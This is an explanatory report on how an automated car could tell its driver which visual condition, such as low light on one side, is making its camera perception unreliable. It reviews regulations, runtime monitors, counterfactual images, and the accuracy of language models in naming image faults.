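# Warnings that tell the driver of an automated vehicle which visual condition is making it unreliable

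## What the driver is asked to do, and what makes a warning usable

An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for part or all of a journey. It detects lanes, vehicles and people with a perception system made up of sensors and trained models. Most of these systems use cameras, and camera images can deteriorate even when every part of the car works as intended. For example, fog can hide the road, a low sun can wash out the lane markings, or half of the scene can be dark. If the car still has a driver, it can then return control to them. The alert may be only a tone, a symbol or a phrase such as "take over", or it may also include the cause, such as "thick fog" or "low light on the left".

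How much naming the cause can help the driver depends on what they were doing when the alert came and how many seconds remain. The driver here is the person in the seat. Some automated vehicles instead have a remote operator, who works from a screen and has a different job.

### The driver's job at Level 2 and Level 3

Engineers classify driving automation by how the work is divided between person and machine. They usually use the six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which the engineering standards body SAE International published in 2018 and revised in 2021. The levels concern the moment-to-moment work of driving, which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what is there, but does not include choosing the destination.

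At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver does the rest, which is mainly watching. The driver must notice when the automation errs and step in "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation*, an industry summary by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. A warning therefore helps the driver with a duty they already have. A driver who looks away still has that duty, because SAE assigns roles by how the system is designed, not by what people actually do.

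At Level 3, the car performs the whole driving task under certain conditions, and the driver may stop watching but must be ready to take over. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines the person in this role as someone able to drive who is receptive to the car's requests and to evident failures of the vehicle. A burst tyre is evident, but a camera image that has gone dark on one side is not, because the car may hold its lane and speed as before, and a driver who is watching a film has no cue that anything has changed. The Level 3 driver therefore depends on the alert more than the Level 2 driver, who is supposed to be supervising the car.

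The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) shows what standby means in practice for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver must stay in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, the car must start handing back control. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Those rules keep a separate category for systems that need a person to fall back on, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a technology vendor.

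When drivers no longer have to watch the road, they do other things, from making phone calls to watching films. Researchers call these non-driving tasks. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) describe how Level 3 automation encourages people to take up such tasks, which then make them worse at taking over. The tasks reduce situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver who looks up from a film has to rebuild all of that, starting with perception. UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to switch off entertainment on its own screens as soon as it asks the driver to take over, but this does not affect what is playing on a phone.

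### Operating limits and the time budget

A Level 3 system drives only within its operating limits (its "operational design domain"), the conditions its makers designed it for. Some limits concern the road and others what the sensors receive. A working draft of European rules by the European Commission (2021) listed a minimum range of vision in fog and a minimum and maximum brightness among the limits a manufacturer might have to state. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, simulated a Level 3 car with one limit of each kind. It could not handle curves with a radius under 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres.

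When the car is about to reach a limit, it issues a takeover request, the signal that the driver must resume control. (SAE's term is "request to intervene"; the UN term is "transition demand".) The time budget is the time from that request until the system can no longer drive. In Matsuo and colleagues' simulator, it was 10 seconds, after which the automation switched off. UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to keep driving while it waits and to intensify the alert within 4 seconds. If the driver has not responded, the car may begin stopping, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. In a severe failure, it may begin sooner.

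Researchers have not settled how long the time budget should be. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers commonly gave distracted drivers 7 seconds, while individual studies recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. They propose that the car should predict how long the particular driver will need in the situation and add a buffer. In the studies for which they could calculate both quantities, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to make a first deliberate input, and the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds. More time is not always better, because a driver may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

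Most of this research treats a limit as a place on the road ahead. A lane closure has a position, so a car that knows the position and its own speed can count down the seconds. With darkness or fog, a car on a real road may not detect that its images are unreliable until they already are. Matsuo and colleagues could start their request 10 seconds before the thick fog because they had chosen where the fog would be. UN Regulation No. 157 counts bad weather as an "unplanned event" and therefore requires the request upon detection. If the driver then has 10 seconds to respond, the car drives on with impaired perception for that time, covering about 220 metres at 80 km/h.

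### What a warning can name

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving at 80 km/h at dusk, with street lamps along the right side of the road and the left side dark. The camera image is clear on the right and nearly black on the left, where the perception system may miss a pedestrian. On a road closed to pedestrians, this could be a road worker or someone who has got out of a broken-down car. UN Regulation No. 157 allows for such people. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view. Above that speed, it must have strategies to make a collision less likely "upon detection" of the pedestrian, but the darkness may prevent that detection.

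A car can warn its driver about darkness, but not about a pedestrian its perception system has missed. Waiting until the pedestrian is in range would also leave too little time, because the regulation's minimum forward detection range for a top speed of 80 km/h is 60 metres, which the car covers in 2.7 seconds at that speed. To help here, a warning has to describe the condition of the image and come before anybody is in danger.

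A warning about an input condition, a property of what the sensors receive, differs from a warning about a road event, such as roadworks, a stopped vehicle or a crosswalk. Most experiments on alerts that name a cause have used road events. Matsuo and colleagues describe two earlier ones, in which an LED bar indicated a roadblock and a voice announced "crosswalk ahead". A driver who hears "roadworks" can look up, find the cones and see at once which way to steer. A warning about an input condition gives the driver less information about what to do. As Matsuo and colleagues point out, a crosswalk is either there or not, whereas fog comes in degrees, and a driver who hears "fog" does not learn how thick it must be to affect the system. In their example, a sharp curve triggers the takeover request in thin fog that is harmless to the system, and a driver who has heard only "take over" may well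 blame the fog. Darkness adds a further difficulty because a camera and a human eye fail at different levels of brightness, so a driver can see that the left is dark without knowing whether it is dark enough to affect the camera.

A warning can also name a broken or blocked sensor, such as a camera with mud on the lens. The driver's view may then be perfect, and wiping the lens may fix the problem. In fog or darkness, nothing needs repair, and the driver has trouble seeing too. UN Regulation No. 157 covers this case with the term "perception malfunction without failure". The distinction is not always clear. Worn lane markings, for example, are a fault in the road that gives the camera poor input.

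Finally, a warning can name the action the driver should take and nothing else. This is the only kind of content that UN Regulation No. 157 requires in a takeover request, which must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel, while explanatory text is optional. The car must separately signal any failure that prevents it from meeting the rules, with at least a visual sign, but it does not have to tell the driver when the reason is bad light or bad weather. The data recorder only has to log that an "unplanned event" led to the request, which covers road construction, bad weather and a load falling from a truck.

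For the car at dusk, three messages are worth comparing:

- "Take over."
- "Low light on the left, take over."
- "I may miss people on the left, take over."

"Take over" gives only the action. "Low light on the left, take over" adds the visual condition and its location. Matsuo and colleagues' simulated car gave a similar warning, "Thick fog, take over!" The driver who hears the low-light warning still has to work out why the light matters. "I may miss people on the left, take over" explains the risk but doesn't mention the light. It also requires more evidence, because someone must have established that this perception system does miss pedestrians in this kind of darkness.

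### Four tests of a usable warning

A usable warning comes in time, and the driver understands it. It changes where the driver looks or what the driver does, and the change is for the better. A warning can pass any of these tests and fail the next, so each needs to be measured separately.

A warning comes in time if the driver's takeover time fits within the time budget. Studies differ on when takeover time ends. Some measure it until the hands return to the wheel, while Liang and colleagues prefer to measure it until the first conscious control input, which researchers usually take to be a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. The choice matters for warnings that name a cause, because an experiment that timed only the hands could miss an effect of the words on the decision that follows. Two of the studies in Liang and colleagues' review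 found that the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly varies from one scenario to another, perhaps because it is largely reflex. Speaking the words also takes time, so a longer message uses up more of the budget.

The driver needs a correct mental model, an accurate idea of what the system can and cannot do. Testing this requires questions with right and wrong answers. For the dusk example, an experimenter might ask whether the car would also have missed somebody on the right, or whether it would have requested a takeover if lamps had stood on both sides. Asking people whether they feel that they understand is easier but less informative. Matsuo and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier experiment by Körber and others, in which the car explained each takeover request 14 seconds after issuing it. Participants reported a better understanding of the system, but nobody checked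 whether they were right. Observing behaviour is a stricter test. Matsuo and colleagues also staged drives in which the car failed to issue a request, and recorded whether people took over unprompted, as someone who knew the system's limits would.

Eye tracking shows whether the warning changes where the driver looks. Gerber and colleagues recorded the gaze of 215 people watching videos in a simulated Level 3 car and mapped, second by second, how their attention moved between the video and the road. For the dusk messages, the obvious measures are whether the driver's first glance at the road goes left and how soon it gets there. Eye tracking cannot confirm that a driver who looked toward the pedestrian noticed them, so it needs support from what the driver then does with the wheel and pedals.

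Drivers can respond to a warning with the wrong action. A driver who hears "on the left" may stare into the dark and overlook a car braking ahead, or brake so hard that the car behind has no time to react. Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by counting collisions, recording how steadily the driver keeps the lane, and using measures such as the smallest time to collision. Time to collision is the time left before two road users would meet if neither changed speed or course. None of these measures is reliable on its own. Liang and colleagues cite the objection that drivers often achieve a comfortable-looking time to collision by braking abruptly. Response speed can also mislead, since drivers with little time tend to take over quickly and drive poorly. The review found 38 different indicators of how well a takeover went and no agreed standard among them, so studies of the same question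 can reach opposite conclusions.

Warnings should also be judged by how much they add to the driver's workload, because a message that gives the driver more to think about might distract them from the road when they most need to watch it. Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire, and sometimes with heart rate or how much the steering wheel wavers.

Many studies also ask drivers whether they liked a warning or trusted the car. These ratings cannot replace any of the four tests. Matsuo and colleagues report that in earlier comparisons people preferred speech combined with a beep to a beep alone, but responded no faster. Trust ratings are even harder to interpret, because more trust is good only if the car is reliable enough to justify it. Gerber and colleagues cite a display of the automation's ability that lowered drivers' trust. Its designers considered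 this a success because trust had moved closer to the car's actual ability. A message that reassures the driver does harm if the car may miss a pedestrian at dusk.

Ratings help predict whether people will put up with a warning. Gerber and colleagues mention a display that showed the car's uncertainty as a heartbeat and interfered with whatever else drivers were doing. They note that people might turn such a display off.

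## How a monitor finds the condition that makes perception unreliable

Before a car can warn its driver about low light, it needs a monitor, a program that runs alongside the perception system and estimates whether that system's output is currently reliable. Most monitors produce only this estimate, but a warning that names the cause also requires identifying that cause correctly.

### How much light matters

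Good evidence supports monitoring light. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five object detectors, the trained models that find and label things in an image. The team, from the US standards institute NIST, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 48 km/h. They set cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction to three levels each, and combined these with four scenes, one with a clear view of the sign and three with an object that made it harder to see. In each of the resulting 972 scenarios, they averaged the probabilities that the five detectors assigned to the stop sign. The average had to reach 0.75 while the car was still more than 25.55 metres away, the distance it needed for a comfortable stop.

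Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect. One detector's predictions varied most when the fog was at its thickest setting and the sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, which means night in the simulator. Vassilev and colleagues group fog and a low sun together as "diminished lighting conditions". A warning needs to separate them, because fog also reduces how far away anything can be seen.

The study covered only stop signs, and the simulator's weather is simpler than real weather. The team also drove a real car towards a stop sign, but they tested it with a person standing in front of the sign, not in darkness. The finding about light therefore comes from simulation, and the study did not measure how often the detectors miss pedestrians at dusk.

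### Detection and attribution

A monitor detects unreliability by estimating whether the perception system is wrong about the current image. Attribution means finding out why. The warning "Take over" requires only detection, but "Low light on the left, take over" also requires attribution.

Detectors attach a confidence to each object they find, but a monitor can't rely on low confidence to reveal every error. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring laser-based detectors, points out that detectors can be confident and wrong, and that a missed object may leave no entry in the output, so there is no confidence value to check. Comparing several detectors doesn't always help either. In one of the NIST road tests, at 40 km/h, all five detectors missed the partly hidden stop sign at the stopping distance, and their outputs agreed almost perfectly.

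Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors by what they check:

- An operating-domain monitor compares the conditions with specified limits, such as a minimum brightness.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the image resembles the data on which the model trained. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that trained on daytime images and then has to work at night.
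- An out-of-model-scope monitor predicts whether this particular model will get this particular image wrong.

A car can easily describe a breach of a brightness limit, because the limit already has a name. But the breach does not prove that perception is failing, since a model may work well beyond its specified limits. A model-scope monitor predicts the failure itself but gives no reason for it. An out-of-distribution monitor detects unusual images, which are only a rough guide to errors because models sometimes work on unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones. For example, a detector trained on thousands of dusk scenes might still miss people in dark clothes, and the out-of-distribution monitor would raise no alarm.

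### Learned rules over driving conditions

A monitor can identify why perception is unreliable by learning which conditions accompany a detector's mistakes. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built such a monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. Its input is a short description of each image, covering the weather, road type, time of day and measurements such as brightness, contrast and blur. During training, the monitor also receives a label showing whether the detector missed an object in that image.

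The monitor groups similar descriptions into clusters, each with a typical example called a prototype. One prototype is "clear, city street, daytime, 0.67", where the number is the image's contrast. The monitor is "fuzzy" because an image can belong to a cluster to a greater or lesser degree, given by the membership function

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

Here o is the description of the new image, p is the prototype and σ is the spread of the cluster. An image that matches the prototype exactly has a membership of 1. At a distance of σ the membership is 1/2, and at twice that distance it is 1/5.

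Each cluster has a rule of the form "IF the conditions resemble this prototype, THEN the predicted error is this value". The value is a weighted sum of the conditions, with weights the monitor learned in training. A prediction of 0 means the detector should be reliable, and 1 means it will probably miss something.

Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 real driving images and found ten clusters. The detector was unreliable in two of them. One was a city street on a clear night, with a brightness of about 18 and low contrast. The other was an overcast city street in daytime, about six times as bright. Engineers can read these clusters and write them into the car's operating limits, as Salvi and colleagues did. A warning could also use them, but each cluster combines several conditions and does not show which of them makes the detector unreliable.

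The monitor was much worse at catching errors. Salvi and colleagues tested it on new images and measured its safety gain and availability cost. Safety gain is the share of images in which the monitor caught a detector error, and availability cost is the share in which it raised an alarm although the detector was right.

| Monitor | Safety gain (higher is better) | Availability cost (lower is better) |
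|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.236 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0.018 | 0.014 |

These results mean that the detector missed an object in about 414 of every 1,000 images. The fuzzy monitor flagged about 18 of those, plus 14 images in which nothing was wrong. In a second test, which counted only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, it caught none. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the monitor improves safety without making the system less available, but their numbers support only the claim about availability.

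They attribute the low safety gain to the choice of test images, which excluded the conditions in which the detector was known to be unreliable and so left less to catch. This is a fair point about collisions, which were rare in the test, but the detector still missed something in two out of five images. This choice also excluded the dark city street, the condition closest to the dusk example, from the benchmark.

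Suppose the lamplit right half of the image in that example has a brightness of 120 and the dark left half 15. The monitor receives only the average for the whole image, about 68, which is far from the dark prototype's 18. It might well match the scene to a reliable cluster and give no warning. If it did raise an alarm, the car could name a property, such as low brightness, but not which side of the image was dark. The car would also need a source for the weather, road type and time of day, which came from dataset labels in the experiment.

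### Latent factors

Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, took an earlier approach that identified the condition from the image itself. They used a neural network called a beta variational autoencoder (beta-VAE). An autoencoder compresses an image into a small set of numbers, its latent variables, and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes latent variables for departing from a standard bell curve, and the number beta sets the weight of that penalty. With a suitable weight, individual latent variables tend to follow individual features of the scene, such as rain or brightness.

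The team's network had 30 latent variables and a beta of 1.4. To find which variables tracked rain and brightness, they used simulated scenes that differed mainly in one of the two and looked for the variable that responded most. They chose variable 2 for rain and variable 25 for brightness.

While the car drives, the monitor measures how far the relevant variables lie from the bell curve in each new image. It then calculates what share of 2,000 reference images were at least as unusual. The monitor combines the last 20 images into a score, known as a martingale, that grows only if the images are consistently unusual, so a single odd image does not trigger an alarm. A general alarm depends on five variables together. If variable 25 also crosses its own threshold, the monitor attributes the alarm to brightness.

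This method worked in the simulator, where the training scenes had brightness settings of up to 50%. When the brightness in a test scene jumped from 25% to 60%, the monitor raised the alarm and attributed it to brightness. It also correctly identified heavy rain, and rain and brightness together. On an unfamiliar road with ordinary light and no rain, it raised the general alarm without attributing it to either condition. A car with this monitor could give the driver a general alert when it detects a problem but cannot identify the cause.

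The monitor took about 12 images to react, or roughly a second at the simulator's 13 images per second. The simulated car moved at only half a metre per second. At the 80 km/h of the dusk example, a car would travel 22 metres during a one-second delay.

The attribution is less precise than these results suggest. Variable 25 also responded to rain, about two-thirds as strongly as the rain variable did. If two features tend to occur together, as darkness and wet roads could in winter, one variable may respond to both, and the method then attributes the alarm to both. The team also tested the monitor on real street images, but with traffic and pedestrians as the features instead of light. They struggled to find image sequences in which only one feature changed.

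For the car at dusk, the beta-VAE would at best output "unusual brightness". The team tested excess brightness but not darkness. The alarm alone would not distinguish glare from darkness, because the distance from the bell curve grows whether a variable rises or falls. Like the fuzzy monitor, the beta-VAE gives no location.

### Image regions

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, worked on location. They start with a competency score, an estimate of the probability that a model has classified an image correctly:

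competency score = P(correct, if the image resembles the training data) × P(the image resembles the training data)

The monitor scores an image by multiplying the probability that the model is right if the image is familiar by the probability that the image is familiar. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.27. The score is a cautious estimate because it counts every unfamiliar image as one the model gets wrong. When the score falls below a threshold, the monitor looks for the parts of the image responsible. Pohland and Tomlin compared five ways of doing this on images of a simulated moon base, German speed limit signs and a park. The test images contained things that were absent from the models' training data, such as astronauts or a 20 km/h sign.

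| Method | How it scores a region | Unfamiliar pixels found (moon / signs / park) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Computes competency for that part of the image alone | 70% / 54% / 48% | 0.26–24 s |
| Masking | Hides everything else and computes competency | 33% / 20% / 29% | 0.15–5.2 s |
| Perturbation | Alters the region and checks whether competency rises | 30% / 32% / 22% | 0.12–5.2 s |
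| Gradients | Calculates how strongly competency depends on its pixels | 51% / 61% / 81% | 0.07–0.32 s |
| Reconstruction | Hides the region and measures how badly an autoencoder fills it in | 89% / 58% / 79% | 0.05–0.11 s |

Reconstruction was the most promising method overall, but its maps were not always precise. On the speed limit signs, only about a quarter of the pixels it flagged belonged to the unfamiliar digit.

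It is uncertain how these methods would treat a dark roadside. Gradients worked poorly on dark structures that blended into the lunar background. Reconstruction might fail for a different reason, because an autoencoder can probably fill in a plain black area easily, and the method would count that area as familiar. Pohland and Tomlin tested unfamiliar content, not poor light, and they name image brightness as a subject for future work. The models they studied also assign one label to a whole image, whereas a car has to find many objects at once.

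Newer maps add some information about the kind of uncertainty. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, draw one map of where a model lacks evidence and another of where the evidence conflicts. Their model had no category for statues, and in a photograph of the Statue of Liberty with a parachutist its evidence was split between "parachute" and "church", so the conflict map highlighted both objects. They checked the maps by deleting pixels in order of importance and in reverse order, and measuring how the model's uncertainty changed. The order made a large difference for handwritten digits but a small one for colour photographs. A black roadside ought to appear on the map of missing evidence, but they did not test driving scenes.

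At dusk, a good regional map would highlight the left side of the image, and the car could tell the driver where the problem was. But the car couldn't identify low light as the cause, because an unfamiliar vehicle or a smear on the lens might produce the same highlight.

### Joining the place to the property

"Low light on the left" combines a place with a property. The regional maps can supply the place, and the fuzzy monitor and the beta-VAE can supply the property, but running a map alongside one of these monitors would not be enough. The map might highlight the left because of an overturned trailer, while the other monitor reports low brightness because the sky is dark. Together they would produce a false warning of low light on the left.

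A simple remedy is to measure the property separately in each region and then test whether it matters:

1. Divide the image into a few fixed regions, such as left, centre and right, and measure the brightness of each.
2. When the competency score is low, pick out any region that is darker than the level at which the model is known to work.
3. Brighten that region, leave the rest of the image alone and compute the score again.
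4. For comparison, brighten another region by the same amount, and make a different change to the dark region, such as sharpening it.

Suppose the score starts at 0.40. Brightening the left side of the image raises it to 0.75, while brightening the right side or sharpening the left leaves it near 0.40. The warning could then reasonably name low light on the left. If every change raised the score, or none did, an alert that names no condition would be safer.

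Brightening regions of the image is a variation on Pohland and Tomlin's perturbation method, which blurred regions, added noise to them or replaced their pixels. An image altered so that the model becomes confident is called a counterfactual image. Perturbation took over 5 seconds per image on the speed limit signs, partly because it tested many small segments. Testing three large regions would need only a handful of extra runs, and a driver has little use for a more exact location than "left".

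A negative result from this test does not rule out low light, because brightening a dark image does not recover what the camera failed to record. If the pedestrian's pixels are as black as the background, they will still match it after brightening, and the score may not rise even though darkness is the only problem.

A positive result can also mislead, because a higher score doesn't mean the model is now right. The brightened image may only look more like the daytime images the model trained on, while the model still misses the pedestrian. The score also has to describe the whole scene. A test based on the confidence of individual detections would have the problem that *TRIM* describes, because an undetected pedestrian has no confidence score to raise.

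### Present, but not the cause

Even when the left side is dark, the darkness may not have caused the failure. Williams (2025), in *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework*, traces a single missed car to several possible factors, including motion blur, headlight glare and low light. These depend on the camera, the other car, the mist and the sun. A monitor that checks only for low light will detect it in such a scene and miss the other factors.

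The NIST simulations contain a good illustration. In four of the scenarios that Vassilev and colleagues describe in detail, a parked ambulance partly hid the stop sign:

| Conditions, all with the ambulance | Distance at which average confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear daylight | about 13.5 m |
| Rain at night | about 12.5 m |
| Cloud and rain by day | 11–12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night | 11–12 m |

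The car needed 25.55 metres to stop, so the detectors were far too late in all four scenarios. In the two night scenarios, a brightness monitor would have correctly reported low light. But clear daylight gained the car only a metre or two, so the ambulance was the main obstacle, and a "low light" warning would have given the driver the wrong reason.

To tell which of two conditions makes perception unreliable, an experimenter has to change one and keep everything else the same. Testing darkness and an ambulance takes four runs, one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. If the detectors fail whenever the ambulance is there, whatever the light, the ambulance is the cause. If they fail only when it is also dark, both conditions contribute, and a warning that named only one would be incomplete. Simulators make these comparisons easy, but the number of runs multiplies with every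 condition added. Vassilev and colleagues list this as a limitation of their design.

Real images rarely come in such neat sets, so researchers use statistics instead. *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (2026), a study of wildlife cameras, shows why it matters to analyse conditions together. When analysed separately, poor brightness, poor contrast, blur, crowding and cluttered backgrounds all seemed to make detectors miss birds. In a joint analysis that partly allowed for differences between videos, the links that recurred most often were with brightness and contrast. Such an analysis can show that darkness usually matters for a given detector, but not that it caused the failure in the image the car has just recorded, so the car would also need a test such as brightening the region.

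For the dusk example, the most direct evidence would come from a test track. An experimenter could stand a dummy pedestrian on the left side of the road and drive past repeatedly with the lamps on that side switched on or off, without changing the dummy's position or clothing. If the detector found the dummy with the lamps on and missed it with them off, low light would have caused the misses. Repeating the drives at intermediate light levels would give the brightness threshold for step 2 and the evidence a manufacturer needs before its cars can warn, "I may miss people on the left."

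## How the condition is put into words, and how often the words are right

A monitor produces a score, a rule or a highlighted region, which the car must then turn into words. Engineers can write one phrase in advance for each condition the monitor recognises, or a language model that accepts images can compose a sentence about the camera image. The model could describe conditions nobody thought to list, but its sentences can also be wrong in ways a fixed phrase cannot.

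### Comparing the image with a better one

*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2025) tested the free-text approach. Pohland and Tomlin's earlier maps could highlight an unfamiliar object but couldn't show that a whole image was too bright or too noisy. In the 2025 paper, they created a counterfactual version of each image and gave a language model both versions to compare.

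The process starts when an image's competency score falls below a threshold. A program then searches for a similar image that scores above it. In the simplest version, the search minimises this loss:

L(X′) = −ρ(X′) + γ · d(X, X′)

Here X is the original image, X′ is the altered one, ρ is the competency score, d measures how different the two images look, and γ sets how much that difference counts. The program starts with a copy of the original and changes its pixels in small steps that lower the loss. It stops when the score passes the threshold or it reaches the step limit.

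If γ is 1 and the original image scores 0.30, its loss is −0.30. An altered image that scores 0.90 and differs from the original by 0.20 has a loss of −0.70. Another scores 0.95 but differs by 0.60, so its loss is −0.35. The search selects the first altered image, despite its slightly lower score, because it is closer to the original.

Pohland and Tomlin compared five ways of making the counterfactual. Success means that the new image scored above the threshold.

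| Method | How it makes the counterfactual | Success (moon / signs) | Time per image (moon / signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image gradient descent | Changes pixels and keeps the image looking similar | 80% / 98% | 1.2 s / 2.9 s |
| Feature gradient descent | Changes pixels and keeps the classifier's internal features similar | 81% / 96% | 3.2 s / 5.4 s |
| Reconstruction | Uses an autoencoder's copy of the image | 89% / 75% | 0.005 s / 0.014 s |
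| Latent gradient descent | Changes the autoencoder's compressed version of the image | 98% / 100% | 1.0 s / 4.3 s |
| Latent nearest neighbour | Rebuilds the most similar image from a stored set | 99.5% / 91% | 0.007 s / 0.016 s |

The two methods that change pixels directly often raised the score without correcting the fault, and sometimes the change was too faint to notice. The other three often corrected it, for example by darkening an overexposed image, so Pohland and Tomlin used only those three with the language model.

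A car at 80 km/h covers about 95 metres in 4.3 seconds, but less than half a metre in 0.016 seconds. The two fastest methods led to explanations about as accurate as those from latent gradient descent, so generating the counterfactual need not delay a warning. These times do not include the time the language model then takes to write the sentence.

That model was the 11-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2. The prompt described the classifier's training images and a second model that estimates whether the classifier is right. The two images followed side by side, with a note that the classifier was less confident about the left one. The model's task was to write one sentence on which properties of that image might be responsible. For comparison, the model also received a version of the prompt with only the original image.

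### How often the sentence named the true cause

Pohland and Tomlin again used images of a simulated lunar surface and of German speed limit signs. They chose six causes of low competency and collected 100 images for each cause in each dataset, then checked by hand whether each sentence named the true cause. The ranges below cover the three counterfactual methods.

| True cause | Original image only (moon / signs) | With a counterfactual (moon / signs) |
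|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar content | 8% / 2% | 21–28% / 0–1% |
| Brightness | 1% / 4% | 7–10% / 12–21% |
| Contrast | 6% / 0% | 8–13% / 1–3% |
| Saturation | 1% / 0% | 7–14% / 11–14% |
| Noise | 6% / 10% | 73–82% / 64–74% |
| Pixelation | 91% / 98% | 77–87% / 81% |
| Average | 19% / 19% | 35–37% / 29–31% |

Without a counterfactual, the model showed almost no ability to tell the causes apart. Its average was 19%, and a model that blamed pixelation every time would score 17%. In two of the published examples, LLaMA described an overexposed sign and a noisy one as pixelated. The counterfactual raised the average mainly by helping the model recognise noise. For brightness, the cause closest to the dusk example, about four out of five explanations were wrong even in the best result.

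Some of the errors would be especially confusing for a driver. In one case, the model hallucinated and named a small blue object in the corner of the image as the problem, when the real problem was excessive saturation. In another, it inverted the reason and gave low contrast as the problem when the contrast was too high. Pohland and Tomlin saw inverted reasons mostly when the model had a counterfactual, perhaps because it then had to keep track of which image had the fault. In a car, this kind of error could produce a warning about low light when the real problem is glare.

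Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, greatly improved the results, raising average accuracy to 96–100%. For each dataset, Pohland and Tomlin used 3,000 additional images, each paired with a stock sentence such as "The original image is over-saturated." Accuracy for brightness reached 81–90% on the lunar images and 99–100% on the signs. The counterfactual no longer helped, and on the lunar images the model recognised brightness problems less often with it (81–84%) than without it (90%).

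The fine-tuned model had in effect learned to choose from a list of six causes. The test images had the same six causes as the training images, and Pohland and Tomlin had made most of them the same way, by altering a clear image. The experiment does not show how the model would handle a seventh cause, or dusk, when a camera image may be dark, noisy and blurred at once. Apart from the unfamiliar objects and digits, every fault affected the whole image, so no image was dark on only one side. The experiment also did not include any drivers.

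Another limitation is that these percentages show how often the model names brightness when brightness is the cause, but a driver who hears "low light" needs to know how often that phrase is true. That depends on how common low light is among all alerts. Suppose it causes 50 of 1,000 alerts, and the car correctly says "low light" in 45 of them. If the car also says "low light" in 5% of the other 950 alerts, that adds about 48 false explanations, and the phrase is wrong slightly more often than it is right.

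### Newer language models

LLaMA 3.2 dates from 2024, and newer models have been tested on harder tasks that measure the same ability. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) gave 18 models 13,500 distorted images and asked them to choose the type and severity of each distortion from four options. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 61.9% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 51.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a sample of the images, the majority vote of three people was right 65.7% of the time. Brightness and contrast changes were among the hardest distortions to identify, with Qwen3.5 27B right 59.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 51.4%.

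A driver needs less precision than this test required. One of the wrong options always named the right distortion at the wrong severity, but a "low light" warning is useful without a severity grade from 1 to 5. The human participants identified the type of distortion correctly in 84% of their answers. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 38% on the mildest distortions to 73% on the strongest, which are the most likely to justify a takeover request. Reasoning step by step before answering lowered accuracy in four of the five models that Goyal and colleagues tested with and without it, so longer reasoning may not improve a warning.

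A warning such as "low light on the left" must also identify the location. In *Visual Distortion Detection in UGC Images Using Large Multimodal Models*, Jia, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could draw a box around each distorted region and name the distortion. InternVL3.5-8B, a general-purpose model, reached an average precision of 0.34 out of 1 for underexposed regions. A box counted only if it overlapped the true region sufficiently, which is also a stricter standard than a driver needs, since "left" is much easier to get right than the edges of a box.

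### Fluent reasons from poor images

Some driving models already output reasons for their actions, and a car could pass these on to the driver. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested one such model, Nvidia's Alpamayo R1, which plans the car's path and generates a short explanation of the plan. They ran it on 1,996 driving scenes and then degraded the camera images in eight ways, including reducing the brightness to 40% and simulating fog with a visibility of about 100 metres.

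The darkness changed the explanation in 39% of scenes and the dense fog in 34%. Across all eight conditions, nearly every changed explanation named a different action or object. In one example, the model at first kept its distance from the vehicle ahead, but with the degraded images it kept its lane because "no critical agent needs attention". The explanations did not indicate that the images were poor. They were worded as confidently as before, with phrases such as "since the lane ahead is clear".

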